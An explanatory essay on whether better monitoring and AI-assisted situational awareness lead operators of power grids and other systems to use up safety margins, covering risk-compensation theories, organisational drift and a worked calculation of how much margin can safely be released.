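# Whether better situational awareness from AI erodes the safety margins it reveals

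## What safety margins cover and what better information changes

People who run power grids, airspace, banks and nuclear reactors keep a safety margin between where they operate and where they expect the system to fail, partly because they don't know the failure point exactly. When better monitoring or forecasting shows them more, some of the margin turns out to be spare, and using it is usually profitable.

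An overhead power line is a simple example. Current heats the wire, which makes it stretch and sag towards the trees below, and a very hot wire loses strength permanently. So the line's owner sets a rating, the largest current it allows. Traditionally, engineers calculate the rating for hot weather with almost no wind and keep it fixed for a season or longer. *Forecasting Dynamic Thermal Line Ratings*, a brochure from CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, gives an example of how much wind changes the current a line can carry. At 35°C in full sun, a line whose wire is allowed to reach 75°C can carry 750 amperes with a breeze of 0.61 metres per second across the wire, and 1,200 amperes, or 60% more, with a breeze of 3 metres per second.

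Now suppose a sensor beside the line measures a wind of 3 metres per second. Software uses current conditions to calculate a measured limit, which is now 450 amperes above the fixed one. There is cheap power at one end of the line and demand at the other. If the operator sends more and the wind then drops, the wire heats up over roughly 5 to 20 minutes, so she has about that long to notice and cut the flow. Whether she should send more depends on what purpose, if any, the unused 450 amperes served.

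### What the margin was for

*Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003), published by the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, defines a safety margin in terms of a physical quantity, such as temperature. The margin is the difference (or ratio) between the value beyond which a component fails and the actual value in the plant. Engineers often know neither value precisely, so in practice they measure from the regulator's limit to a calculated value. This calculation omits some of the real margin, which lies beyond the regulator's limit.

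*Safe Design* (Hansson 2006) lists five sources of failure that safety margins traditionally cover: heavier loads than anyone foresaw, worse materials, imperfect theory of how the thing fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. For a question about information, it helps to add measurement error and regroup the sources into ordinary variation, measurement error, model error, and events nobody listed.

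Ordinary variation includes hourly changes in the wind and differences in strength between batches of metal. Sensors help most with this kind of uncertainty. With a wind sensor, the operator no longer has to treat every hour as the stillest of the year, even though the wind varies as much as before. A forecast does the same for the hours ahead, though less well. Engineers can often describe variation with a probability distribution, but Hansson points out that test data may not show which distribution is right. Two standard distributions can agree in the middle and differ widely at the extremes, where failures occur.

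Replacing an instrument with a better one reduces measurement error. But the old fixed limit did not depend on a live instrument, so the first sensor on a line also introduces a new source of error.

Model error is the difference between the calculation and reality, including mistakes people make in applying the calculation. A sensor reduces it only if somebody uses the readings to test the model. For example, wind speed varies along a power line. If the sensor is on an open ridge with wind at 3 metres per second, while one sheltered stretch gets 0.61, an operator who trusts the reading sends 1,200 amperes through wire that can take only 750. The sensor may be accurate to within the few percent its data sheet specifies, but the difference in wind along the line is an unmodelled error, meaning one that the stated uncertainty leaves out.

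Partial information can be worse than none. *Increasing Transmission Line Capacity Through Ratings* (2022), from the US electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, discusses ratings that engineers adjust for air temperature but not for wind. On a cool, still day, this adjustment raises the line's limit even though the wire gets little cooling without wind, and the line can easily run more than 30°C hotter than engineers assumed.

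Safety margins also cover events nobody listed. Sensors do little about these, because somebody usually has to think of a hazard before anybody measures for it. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett estimated how much of the Space Shuttle's risk came from such events. They started from a late NASA risk model, which other analysts had already applied retrospectively to every launch, and removed what engineers had learned from the Challenger and Columbia accidents. They estimated that the actual risk before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, was about five times as high as a detailed analysis at the time would have given. Before the 87th flight, it was about three times as high. Less careful estimates were much further off. In 1982 a consultancy put the chance of losing a crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1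 in 10,000, while the retrospective analysis put it at about 1 in 12 for the first flight.

These ratios are rough because they come from one programme and two accidents. Engineers knew before the accidents that seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated both dangers. The category "events nobody listed" therefore has to include events that somebody listed and then dismissed.

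Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved, and that money could save more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and a calculation can't easily correct for its own errors. But this argument sets no limit on how much margin to keep. It would also justify a second set of lifeboats, and unused margin is expensive. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) recommend using probabilities to set priorities and compare safety measures, and plain reserves to guard against dangers to which nobody can give a meaningful probability. The Shuttle ratios at least suggest a size for the reserve, a multiple of the calculated risk based on how wrong past calculations were.

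A sensor can also show that a line has no safety margin. EPRI reports cases in which companies using traditional fixed ratings exceeded a line's true capacity more than 10% of the time. The best use of the new information on such a line is to send less power through it.

### Situational awareness, and what AI adds to it

All this gives the operator situational awareness. *Situational Awareness*, an overview from the engineering body IEEE, credits the formal definition to a 1995 paper by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. The definition has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what is likely to happen next. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a 2026 review, describes this as still the dominant framework in fields from aviation to healthcare. For the operator of the line, perceiving means reading the wind and the current.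 Understanding means realising that this line is also the backup for a neighbouring line that is out for repair. Projecting means expecting the wind to fall at dusk while demand climbs.

AI can help at each level of situational awareness. It can improve perception by estimating conditions between sensors. *Variable Transmission Line Ratings* (Gentle, Alam and colleagues, 2024), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, mentions a New York utility that combined wind-based ratings with machine learning to find hot spots and the stretches that limit a whole line. AI can also improve understanding by combining several warning signs. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives the example of a transformer in which ageing oil, wearing insulation and overheating together are signs of coming failure, a pattern that an alarm on one temperature can miss. Dalrymple, who directs a British government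 research programme on AI with safety guarantees, argues that grid operators are cautious because they lack a detailed sense of how close they are to a blackout. As an example of projection, *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* describes a system at the French grid operator that anticipates conditions over the next 48 hours.

In all these examples the AI is an adviser that estimates, forecasts or recommends, while a person or conventional controls act. The decision to send more power depends mostly on projection, because the wire has to carry it safely for the next half hour as well as now. Projection is also the hardest level of situational awareness to check at the time. CIGRE notes that wind forecasts beyond about six hours need weather models, most of which divide the land into cells around 10 kilometres across. Cells that large can miss a sheltered valley. Dalrymple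 has a related worry that tests of the AI may not have included rare combinations of events, such as a transformer overheating in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output.

### Risk per operation, total risk and the worst accident

"Did risk fall?" can have three different answers. Risk per operation is the chance of an accident on one flight, or in one hour at a given load. Total risk also depends on exposure, which is how much of the activity takes place:

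total risk = risk per operation × exposure

If better radar halves the chance of a collision per flight and airlines respond by flying three times as many flights, each trip is safer but the total number of collisions rises by half. The extra flights are worth something to their passengers, so this may not be a worse result overall, but it is worse for people who live under the flight path.

The size of the worst accident can change independently of both. Gentle and colleagues warn that weather-based ratings let companies run the grid closer to its design limits, which can magnify the effect of an outage. When one line fails, its current shifts to other lines, which need spare capacity to carry it. The *Titanic*, an example Hansson uses, combined better protection against small leaks with less protection against a sinking. Four of its sixteen watertight compartments could flood without danger,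 but the owners supplied lifeboats for only about half the people aboard.

In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) describe the same trade-off in hospitals. Managers tie units closely together to gain efficiency or reduce minor mishaps. The accidents that remain are larger and harder to foresee, because trouble in one ward now spreads to the others.

An average can hide the difference between frequent small accidents and rare large ones. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) treats the frequency and consequences of an accident separately, but also multiplies them and adds up the results to get the expected damage per year. One death every year and a thousand deaths once every thousand years give the same total. After thirty years without a death, an operator could rule out the first pattern but would have learned almost nothing about the second.

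### Kept, partly spent, fully spent, overspent

Spending margin means running closer to the limit, or doing more, because better information or protection seems to allow it. In an invented example, the line under the fixed limit is over its true capacity in 10 hours out of every 1,000, all on still nights. The company installs a sensor, which operators use only as a warning. The figure drops to 2, and the company has kept the margin. Then it starts to send more power on windy days. If the figure rises to 6, the company has spent part of its safety gain. At 10, it has spent all of it. At 15, it has overspent, and the line is more dangerous than it was before the sensor.

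The current alone is not enough to tell which of these has happened. An operator who sends 1,000 amperes on windy afternoons and 650 on still nights may move more power in a day, with fewer dangerous hours, than one who sends a constant 750. The answer can also depend on the measure. In the radar example, each flight kept the full safety gain, but the airlines added so many flights that the total risk rose above its earlier level.

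Becoming less cautious after a safety gain is called risk compensation. Risk homeostasis, a stronger and much disputed theory, holds that people adjust their behavior until risk returns to a level they accept. If that theory is right, these adjustments would normally cancel out the whole safety gain.

### Who decides, and whether anyone does

The control-room operator chooses how much power flows through a line, up to a rating set by the company that owns it. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission decides which rating methods are acceptable, and it has pushed companies to release some of the safety margin. Its Order 881, issued in December 2021, requires them to adjust ratings for air temperature at least hourly. The *AAR and DLR Report* (2026) from ACORE, a renewable-energy trade body, puts the typical gain in capacity at 5% to 15%, and at 10% to 40% or more for ratings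 that include wind.

When a company or a regulator deliberately cuts a margin, somebody writes down the old limit, the new one and the assumptions behind the change. Ideally they also set a more cautious fallback limit for times when they lose or doubt the better information. The IAEA says that better analysis and equipment reveal margin, and that a plant can use some of it to improve performance if engineers first work out at least whether a change would increase or reduce the margin.

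Drift leaves no such record. Cook and Rasmussen say that an organisation has an accepted boundary some way short of the real danger, and that people occasionally cross it under pressure of cost or workload. Usually nothing happens, so the accepted boundary gradually moves closer to the danger. In one hospital, staff had got into the habit of starting operations before an intensive-care bed was free, expecting one to open up, though nobody had ever decided that this risk was acceptable. One day the patient who was due to leave such a bed got worse, and the surgeons had to cancel an operation with their own patient already under anaesthetic. Cook and Rasmussen suggest that this kind of drift may offset the safety gains from new information technology, but they offer this as a model and say that there are few research results in the area.

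According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, engineers in the 1970s set nuclear reactor limits with crude and deliberately pessimistic models. Researchers then spent ten to fifteen years mainly trying to find out how large the margins really were. By the time the better models were ready, electricity markets were opening to competition and owners wanted more output. Some plants that could not pass the old calculation at the higher output they planned passed the new one. People in the industry said that the new methods had "liberated" margin, which the plants then used. Researchers rarely studied the margins themselves, because analyses to justify plant changes came first. Major changes such as power increases got an in-depth safety analysis, but small ones that nobody tested individually could add up. The agency warns that changes made together can have a larger effect than the sum of their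 separate effects.

Approval provides a known starting point to go back to, but it is no guarantee either, since a regulator may rely on the same model as the company.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Serious accidents are rare, which limits all the evidence on whether using up margin is safe. Suppose a line runs above its old limit for a year, or 8,760 hours, without a failure. By the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), that rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 2,900 hours. Even that bound assumes the hours are independent, and they aren't, because weather persists from one hour to the next. A field trial can therefore show how much margin a sensor revealed and what operators did with it, but it provides very little evidence about disasters. Long-run safety records cover enough hours to catch rare events, but equipment, training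 and traffic all changed over the same decades.

Statistical studies compare organisations that adopted better information with others that did not. But a bank that buys a sophisticated risk model may already have wanted to take more risk, so any extra risk it takes may not be due to the model. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people at random, though the sessions are short and the stakes usually low. Theory can establish the conditions under which people would use up a whole safety gain by taking more risk, and a calculation can show how much margin a given error allows, but neither shows what people actually do. Simulations can cover decades, but the modellers decide how people in them behave. Incident reports give the most detail on how things go wrong. They cannot show how often using up margin leads to an incident, because nobody writes a report when an operator uses some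 margin and nothing happens.

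## Theories of why safety gains are spent

Some theories of why safety gains are spent are about individuals, such as a driver who speeds up because her car has better brakes. Others are about organisations under pressure to produce more. They disagree about how much of a safety gain people give back. To measure this, a traffic-safety text from Science Serving Society starts from the improvement engineers expect if road users behave exactly as before. If engineers expect a new guardrail to cut deaths by 10% and deaths fall by only 6%, drivers have offset 40% of the expected gain. An offset above 100% means that deaths have risen.

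### Trading safety for speed

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the benefit. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he recalls that a research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and couldn't find any improvement.

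Peltzman argued that drivers had exchanged the extra safety for speed. A 1977 critique, *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises his model, in which drivers weigh the time they save by driving faster, which they can use to earn more, against the loss they expect from a crash. The model therefore assumes that drivers know speed makes a crash more likely and notice when new equipment makes a crash less harmful.

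A simple version of the model has a driver choosing the speed *v* that gives the largest value of

B(v) − p(v) × L

where B is what a faster trip is worth to her, p is the chance of a crash and L is her loss if she crashes. At the best speed, going slightly faster would gain her exactly as much as it would cost in added risk, or B′(v) = p′(v) × L. A seat belt reduces L. Going faster is now worth more than it costs, so she speeds up until the two sides are equal again.

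How much of the safety gain the driver gives up by driving faster depends on how quickly extra speed loses its value to her. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the chance of a crash rises with the fourth power of speed, and new equipment halves the driver's loss in a crash.

| Value of going slightly faster | Speed | Crashes | Driver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every speed | +26% | +152% | +26% |
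| Halves when speed doubles | +19% | +100% | No change |
| Falls to a quarter when speed doubles | +15% | +74% | −13% |

In this model, a full offset, as in the middle row, is a coincidence. Crashes increase in all three rows, and pedestrians have no seat belts, so the most distinctive prediction is that some deaths shift from people inside cars to people outside them. According to Econlib, Peltzman found fewer deaths among occupants and more among pedestrians and motorcyclists. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most later tests also found some offset but used aggregate data. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, put the offset far below the engineering gain.

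The theory predicts that drivers respond only to protection they can feel, so it would count against the theory if they got such protection and did not change how they drove. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* illustrates this with brakes, which encourage people to drive faster, and shatterproof windscreens, which don't. Several of the features Peltzman studied make no difference to the driver until she crashes, so it would be surprising if drivers had offset the safety benefit of the whole package.

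A sensor that shows 450 amperes of spare capacity on a power line is at the other extreme, because its purpose is to make the margin noticeable.

### Risk homeostasis and the risk thermostat

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), arguing that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk the population is aiming for.

The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), from the UN's labour agency, sets out the theory's premises. People have a target level of risk, which depends on the costs and benefits they see in safe and risky behaviour. They become more careful when they perceive more risk than their target, and less careful when they perceive less. Accidents resulting from their behaviour then influence how much risk they perceive. A safety measure therefore has a lasting effect only if it changes the target.

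The entry compares this to a thermostat. A slow heater or an insensitive thermometer makes the temperature swing more widely, but the average stays at the set temperature. It also gives the hypothetical example of a cigarette half as deadly as today's. Smokers would smoke twice as many, fewer would quit and more people would start, so deaths from smoking would rise. People would then give up other unhealthy habits until total lifestyle-related deaths returned to their previous level.

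Under the theory, the actual risk can stay above or below the target only if people consistently misjudge the danger, just as a house stays too cold if its thermometer always reads too high. When Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to the right, serious accidents fell sharply at first. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, accidents returned to their earlier trend once drivers learned that the roads were less dangerous than they had thought.

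This exception matters a great deal for situational awareness because better information closes the gap between perceived and actual risk. If the theory is right, better information reduces safety where people had been too cautious and improves it where they had been too confident. A grid operator who had overestimated the danger on a line would add load when a sensor showed spare capacity, raising the actual risk to her target. An operator who learned that a line was over its limit would cut the load, lowering the risk.

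The main objection is that the theory is hard to test. Nobody can measure target risk directly, so researchers may infer it from the accident rate it is supposed to explain. If deaths fall after a new safety law and stay down, a defender can reply that the target fell as well, that drivers still misjudge the danger, or that people now take more risks somewhere else. Without these replies, the theory predicts an offset of exactly 100% for every measure that doesn't change the target, and one lasting exception would refute it.

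Wilde responds by looking for factors that change the target level of risk and that researchers can observe independently of it. *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety* argues that the state of the economy changes how much risk people accept in return for the benefits of driving, and uses this to explain yearly changes in road deaths per head in seven countries. But accepted risk here includes how much people drive, so a recession that reduced deaths only by reducing driving would seem to support the theory. The ILO Encyclopaedia adds evidence from workplaces, where rewards for accident-free work should lower the target. It cites a review in which every study found that incentives or feedback improved safety, at least in the short term. Workers may hide minor injuries to earn a reward, as the entry notes, though deaths are much harder to hide. Even if the rewards work,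 this supports only the claim that motivation matters, and critics doubt the theory's other claim, that better equipment has no lasting effect.

Defenders also limit "full offset" to accidents per hour on the road or per head of population, so accidents per kilometre may still fall. Suppose drivers average 50 km/h and have 10 accidents per 10 million kilometres, which is 50 per million hours. After a road improvement they average 62.5 km/h and have 8 accidents per 10 million kilometres, which is still 50 per million hours. Under Wilde's theory, this is a complete offset, but anyone who drives the same route to work as before is a fifth less likely to have an accident on the way.

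A cleaner test would be to raise the penalty for a crash for some drivers and widen the lanes for others. According to the theory, only the higher penalty should change the long-run accident rate per hour.

In *Risky Business*, the geographer John Adams (1999) describes a looser version of the same idea, a "risk thermostat" whose setting varies from person to person and rises with the rewards of taking a risk. People sense danger from their own and other people's accidents, and balance it against their appetite for risk. Much of this is too general to refute, and the postulate that accidents are a consequence of taking risks is true by definition. The testable part is Adams's claim that legislators can't make people safer than they choose to be. A law that produced a lasting fall in total deaths, with no change in people's appetite for risk, would count against it.

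Adams is more useful on what happens when several people's risk thermostats interact. A lorry driver sharing a road with a cyclist can do great harm but will suffer little. Adams puts the people who make decisions about workplaces and large construction projects in the lorry driver's position. Their own sense of risk may stay steady while the risk to others rises. The accident record can mislead them too. About a third as many children died on British roads in the late 1990s as in 1922, when there was hardly any traffic. Adams attributes the fall to parents keeping their children indoors because they now think the streets are so dangerous.

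### Drifting towards the boundary

An organisation's safety margin can shrink even if nobody in it has a target level of risk. Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes work as moving within a space bounded by business failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Managers encourage the ones that save money, and staff prefer the ones that save effort. These pressures push work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

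*Human factors in control* (2023), a set of slides by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, illustrates the pressure to save effort. An air traffic controller needs 4.7 seconds to give an arriving aircraft a standard instruction and 3 seconds to give a clipped version. With 50 arrivals an hour and about 14 transmissions per arrival, saving one second on each transmission frees more than 11 minutes each hour. A busy controller will find the clipped version very attractive, even though the standard wording is there to prevent misunderstandings.

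Layers of protection make drift harder to notice. When one layer weakens, nothing visible happens as long as the others hold. The safety of one person's shortcut also depends on what people in other departments have done. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people dealt with the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking, and each tried to be cost-effective. None of them could see the combined effect on the ship's stability.

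Rasmussen considers widening a margin alone a weak remedy because people will very likely adapt and use the extra room. Safety then depends on how easily they can recover when close to losing control. If a design that widens the margin also makes loss of control more sudden, it can leave the system less safe than before. Safety campaigns can counteract cost pressure, but only while someone keeps them up.

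Rasmussen's preferred remedy is to make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it. Operating close to a known boundary may be safer than insisting on a large margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure. This is probably the best theoretical case for better situational awareness, and it accepts that people will use up some of the margin. The case depends on the displayed boundary being the real one. The wind sensor on an exposed ridge, for example, shows the operator the wrong boundary for the sheltered stretch of line.

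Rasmussen accepts much of the evidence for risk homeostasis but explains it differently. In this account, drivers stay close to the point where they would lose control because they can feel how the car responds, so they do not need to compare risk with a target. If this is right, a measure that changes the feel of the controls should change behaviour even if the danger stays the same.

The drift theory is easy to confirm after an accident, because investigators can always find shortcuts. Cook and Rasmussen concede that only accidents show unambiguously where the boundary is. A proper test would measure an organisation's distance from known limits for years before any accident. The theory would be wrong if cost pressure grew and that distance stayed the same without any effort to maintain it. Cook and Rasmussen cite US commercial aviation and nuclear power as typical examples of organisations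 that hold their position. These organisations share an accurate picture of where they are operating and rarely move their accepted limits.

### Stretched systems and full hospitals

The "law of stretched systems" is a shorter statement of a similar idea. It began as a remark by the researcher Larry Hirschhorn at a patient-safety workshop in December 1997. Woods and Cook (1998), in *Characteristics of Patient Safety*, report his claim that no system keeps spare capacity for long, because people immediately use each improvement ("we stretch it"). If the claim is taken literally, a single system with lasting slack would refute it. Woods and Cook make it more plausible by limiting it to systems under pressure for resources.

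The law describes what happens to activity, not to risk. Hollnagel lists the goals that Europe's air traffic modernisation programme set for 2020, which included three times the capacity and a tenfold improvement in safety. Planners had thus decided to stretch the system before they had the improvement. If the safety goal means a tenth as many accidents per flight, tripling the traffic would leave 70% fewer accidents in total. If accidents per flight fell only to a third, the total would stay the same.

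*Going solid* explains why a stretched system can become dangerous even if its average distance from the boundary hardly changes. The name is nuclear slang for a steam boiler that has filled completely with water, which makes it suddenly much harder to control. Cook and Rasmussen describe a hospital where a delay in one relative's journey could hold up surgery. A patient could not leave the operating theatre because the recovery room was full. A patient in the recovery room was waiting for an intensive-care bed, and the patient in that bed was well enough to move to an ordinary ward. The ward bed was still occupied by someone who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him.

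The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators matched each new surgical patient with an expected discharge, and senior managers helped decide who got individual beds. Running so full can be profitable because the hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients. But it also gives staff the most reason to distort information when managers most need it to be accurate. Staff can protect their own units by exaggerating how ill their patients are or by claiming that a free bed is being cleaned.

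Cook and Rasmussen treat a system's distance from the boundary and the size of its sudden movements as separate. An information system can make the sudden movements larger without changing the distance, because it links units that used to be independent. This part of the theory would be wrong if completely full hospitals had no larger disruptions than hospitals with spare beds.

### Safety measures that postpone a failure

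In all these theories, people respond to a safety gain by doing more. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) use a similar idea in *AI Safety* to argue that some safety measures do harm. They imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip enough to get her higher but would not prevent the fall. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she will break a few bones if she falls now but may die if she falls later.

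They apply this to AI through four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. A safety measure raises the level of power we expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

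If all four are true, we should not provide the safety measure. Cappelen and colleagues exclude measures that do not obviously let the danger grow, such as sterilising surgical instruments. They leave open whether the argument covers nuclear safety.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. If a failure now would cause 1 unit of damage and a failure later would cause 10, a measure that only postpones the failure makes the damage ten times as large. A measure that might prevent the failure for good is worth having if the chance of prevention is above 90%. If the later failure would cause 1,000 units of damage, that chance has to be above 99.9%. The required chance therefore depends on how fast the potential damage grows and whether it has a ceiling. The damage to the climber has a ceiling, since any fall from above a certain height is fatal.

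Optimists think that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt it, because every safety measure relies on fallible people and devices, and because destruction doesn't require the precision that near-perfect control does. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, there would eventually be a lapse, and the later it came, the more damage it would do. These are reasons to expect failure, but they don't establish the certainty that the first premise requires.

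Another reply is that the argument covers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first attack much larger, but it is obviously right if nobody can stop the other two. They accept this, but answer that an AI catastrophe isn't certain in the way these attacks are, and that a small early failure might help to prevent a larger one. AI that seems safe may also attract more money and become dangerous sooner. They also consider the view that people would learn from a failure, and reply that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. But this treats the climbs as independent, and anyone who expects people to learn from a fall denies that they are. Their better answer is that organisations may apply the lessons too slowly.

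They consider two last replies. The first is that the benefits of AI may outweigh even a catastrophe, which they think is too speculative to rely on. The second is that we can limit the damage, but they argue that a measure that leaves the average date of failure unchanged can still do harm if it makes the date more variable. Suppose damage grows with the square of time, so that a failure in year 10 causes 100 units of damage. If failure is equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average damage is 125 units, because a failure in year 15 causes 225.

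They concede that fixing handles to the rock could leave the climber safer even if she climbed higher, because handles would make a fall less likely and also give her something to grab on the way down. On a power grid, a better estimate of a line's limit resembles chalk if the company uses it to carry more power, while automatic equipment that stops one failure from spreading is more like a handle. Some large blackout is close to certain over several decades, so the first premise is less far-fetched for a grid than it may sound. Simulations of grids that adapt over decades can test whether preventing small blackouts makes large ones worse.

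### Where the theories disagree

| Theory | Who spends the margin | Do they notice? | How much they spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* | A driver weighing time against harm | Yes | Any amount, depending on what speed is worth |
| Wilde | People with a target risk | They notice the risk, if not the target | All of it in the long run, per hour or per head |
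| Adams | People whose choices affect each other | Yes, for risks they can see | All of it for risks they choose, with no fixed total for others |
| Rasmussen | Managers and staff under pressure | Often not | Probably most of it, and more if recovery gets harder |
| Law of stretched systems | Any organisation short of resources | Either | All the spare capacity, with the effect on risk left open |
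| Cappelen and colleagues | Developers of a technology that keeps growing | Either | More than all of it, if failure is certain |

The three theories about individuals don't carry over easily to a control room. An operator who sends more power down a line rarely suffers the losses from a blackout personally, and a company that gains from the extra power may never have experienced a blackout. Wilde's and Adams's theories rely on feedback from accidents, which is weakest for the rare disasters that matter most. Peltzman's model applies better, since it assumes only that someone compares a gain with an expected loss. But if customers bear most of the loss, a company can rationally use too much of the margin.

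Timing could help distinguish a deliberate choice from drift. A company that decides to use the margin its new sensor reveals should raise the load soon after the decision and then stop. If the cause is drift, the load will keep rising slowly for years, even though the sensor reveals no further margin.

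## A calculation of how much margin better information can release

The theories predict how much margin people will use up, but not how much they could safely use up. A hypothetical power line illustrates how to calculate the safe amount. Engineers estimate that the line can carry 1,200 amperes. Their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation, s, of 100 amperes. The operator keeps a safety margin of 3s, so she sends 900 amperes and overloads the line only if the estimate is more than 300 amperes too high.

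*Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution*, a table from the US standards agency NIST, gives the area under the bell curve between its centre and three standard deviations above it as 0.49865. Half the area lies above the centre, so 0.00135 lies beyond three standard deviations. Her chance of an overload is therefore 0.135%, or about 1 in 740.

### The tempting cut

Better monitoring halves the standard deviation to 50 amperes. If she still sends 900 amperes, her margin is six standard deviations instead of three, and the chance of an overload falls to about one in a billion, which looks like far more safety than she needs. If she halves the margin to 150 amperes, it is three standard deviations again and the chance returns to 0.135%. She can then send 1,050 amperes, apparently with no more risk than before.

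Roald and Andersson (2017), in *Chance-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*, calculate the margin on each power line by multiplying the standard deviation of the forecast error by a number that depends on the acceptable chance of an overload. If that chance stays at 0.135%, the number stays at 3, and halving the standard deviation halves the margin. Smaller margins can lower the cost of generation. On one standard test grid, allowing for forecast errors raised that cost by 3.2% to 7.7%, depending on the method.

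### A fault nobody notices

Suppose that in 1 hour out of 100 the true limit is 2s, or 200 amperes, lower than the estimate suggests, because of a fault nobody has noticed. The cause could be a sheltered stretch of line or a hidden instrument bias, which has contributed to real accidents. Assume for now that the old estimate was prone to the same fault. If m is the margin, σ is the current standard deviation, and Q(z) is the chance that a normal error exceeds z standard deviations, then

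risk per hour = 0.99 × Q(m/σ) + 0.01 × Q((m − 2s)/σ)

With the old information, a fault leaves a margin of 100 amperes, or one standard deviation, so she overloads the line in 15.87% of the hours with a fault. The total risk of overload is 0.1336% + 0.1587% = 0.292%.

With better monitoring and the old margin, a fault still leaves 100 amperes of margin, but this is now two standard deviations. She overloads the line in 2.3% of hours with a fault, and the total risk is 0.023%. That is less than a tenth of the old risk, but about 230,000 times the one in a billion she would have calculated if she had ignored faults.

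If she halves the margin, the fault is larger than the margin, so during a fault she is on average 50 amperes over the limit and overloads the line in 84% of hours. Her total risk of overload is 0.1336% from normal hours plus 0.8413% from faulty hours, or 0.975%, more than three times the old risk.

| Information | Margin | Overload chance without a fault | Overload chance with a fault | Total risk per hour |
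|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 300 A (3s) | 0.135% | 15.9% | 0.292% |
| Better | 300 A (3s) | 0.0000001% | 2.3% | 0.023% |
| Better | 227 A (2.27s) | 0.0003% | 29% | 0.29% |
| Better | 150 A (1.5s) | 0.135% | 84% | 0.975% |

The third row shows the break-even margin, where the risk is the same as before the monitoring. Almost all the risk at that margin comes from faults, so a fault can lead to an overload about 29% of the time. A normally distributed error exceeds 0.55 standard deviations that often, so the margin has to cover the 200 amperes of the fault plus 0.55 × 50, or about 227 amperes. The operator can therefore add 73 of the 150 amperes she was tempted to add, slightly less than half, without increasing the risk.

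Better monitoring reduces only the part of the margin that covers measurement error. The part that covers the fault has to stay as it was. The answer is therefore sensitive to what she assumes about faults:

| Assumption | Break-even margin | Share of the tempting cut that is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in 0.1% of hours | 1.59s | 94% |
| Fault in 1% of hours, but new checks catch half of them | 1.91s | 73% |
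| Fault in 1% of hours | 2.27s | 48% |
| Fault in 5% of hours | 2.45s | 37% |
| Fault in 1% of hours, and only with the new sensor | 2.55s | 30% |
| Fault in 1% of hours, but twice as large (4s) | 3.02s | None |

In the last row, the fault is larger than even the original margin. The risk rises slightly, from 0.975% to 0.977%, even if the operator keeps the whole margin. This is because noise sometimes made the old estimate low enough to cancel out the fault, which happens less often with a precise estimate.

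### Whether 1% is a reasonable guess

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to calculations of catastrophic risk. In its example, a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. A flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than stated, but only slightly lower, because the stated risk is already close to zero.

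On how common flaws are, they cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. Neither figure is about grid instruments, but both make 1% look like an ordinary error rate.

Assuming that errors follow a bell curve is optimistic. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and tests in which several laboratories measured the same thing. If the stated uncertainties were right and the errors normal, two measurements would differ by more than three times their combined uncertainty in 0.27% of cases. The actual figure was between 7% and 23%, depending on the field. Doubling the threshold from five times the uncertainty to ten reduced the number of disagreements only three- to sevenfold.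 On a bell curve, doubling it from three to six would reduce the number more than a millionfold.

These were differences between laboratories, which may be larger than the errors of one well-maintained sensor. They undermine the one-in-a-billion figure that made the old margin look absurdly large, but they don't refute the idea of halving the margin. If every error shrinks by half, half the margin gives the same protection, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

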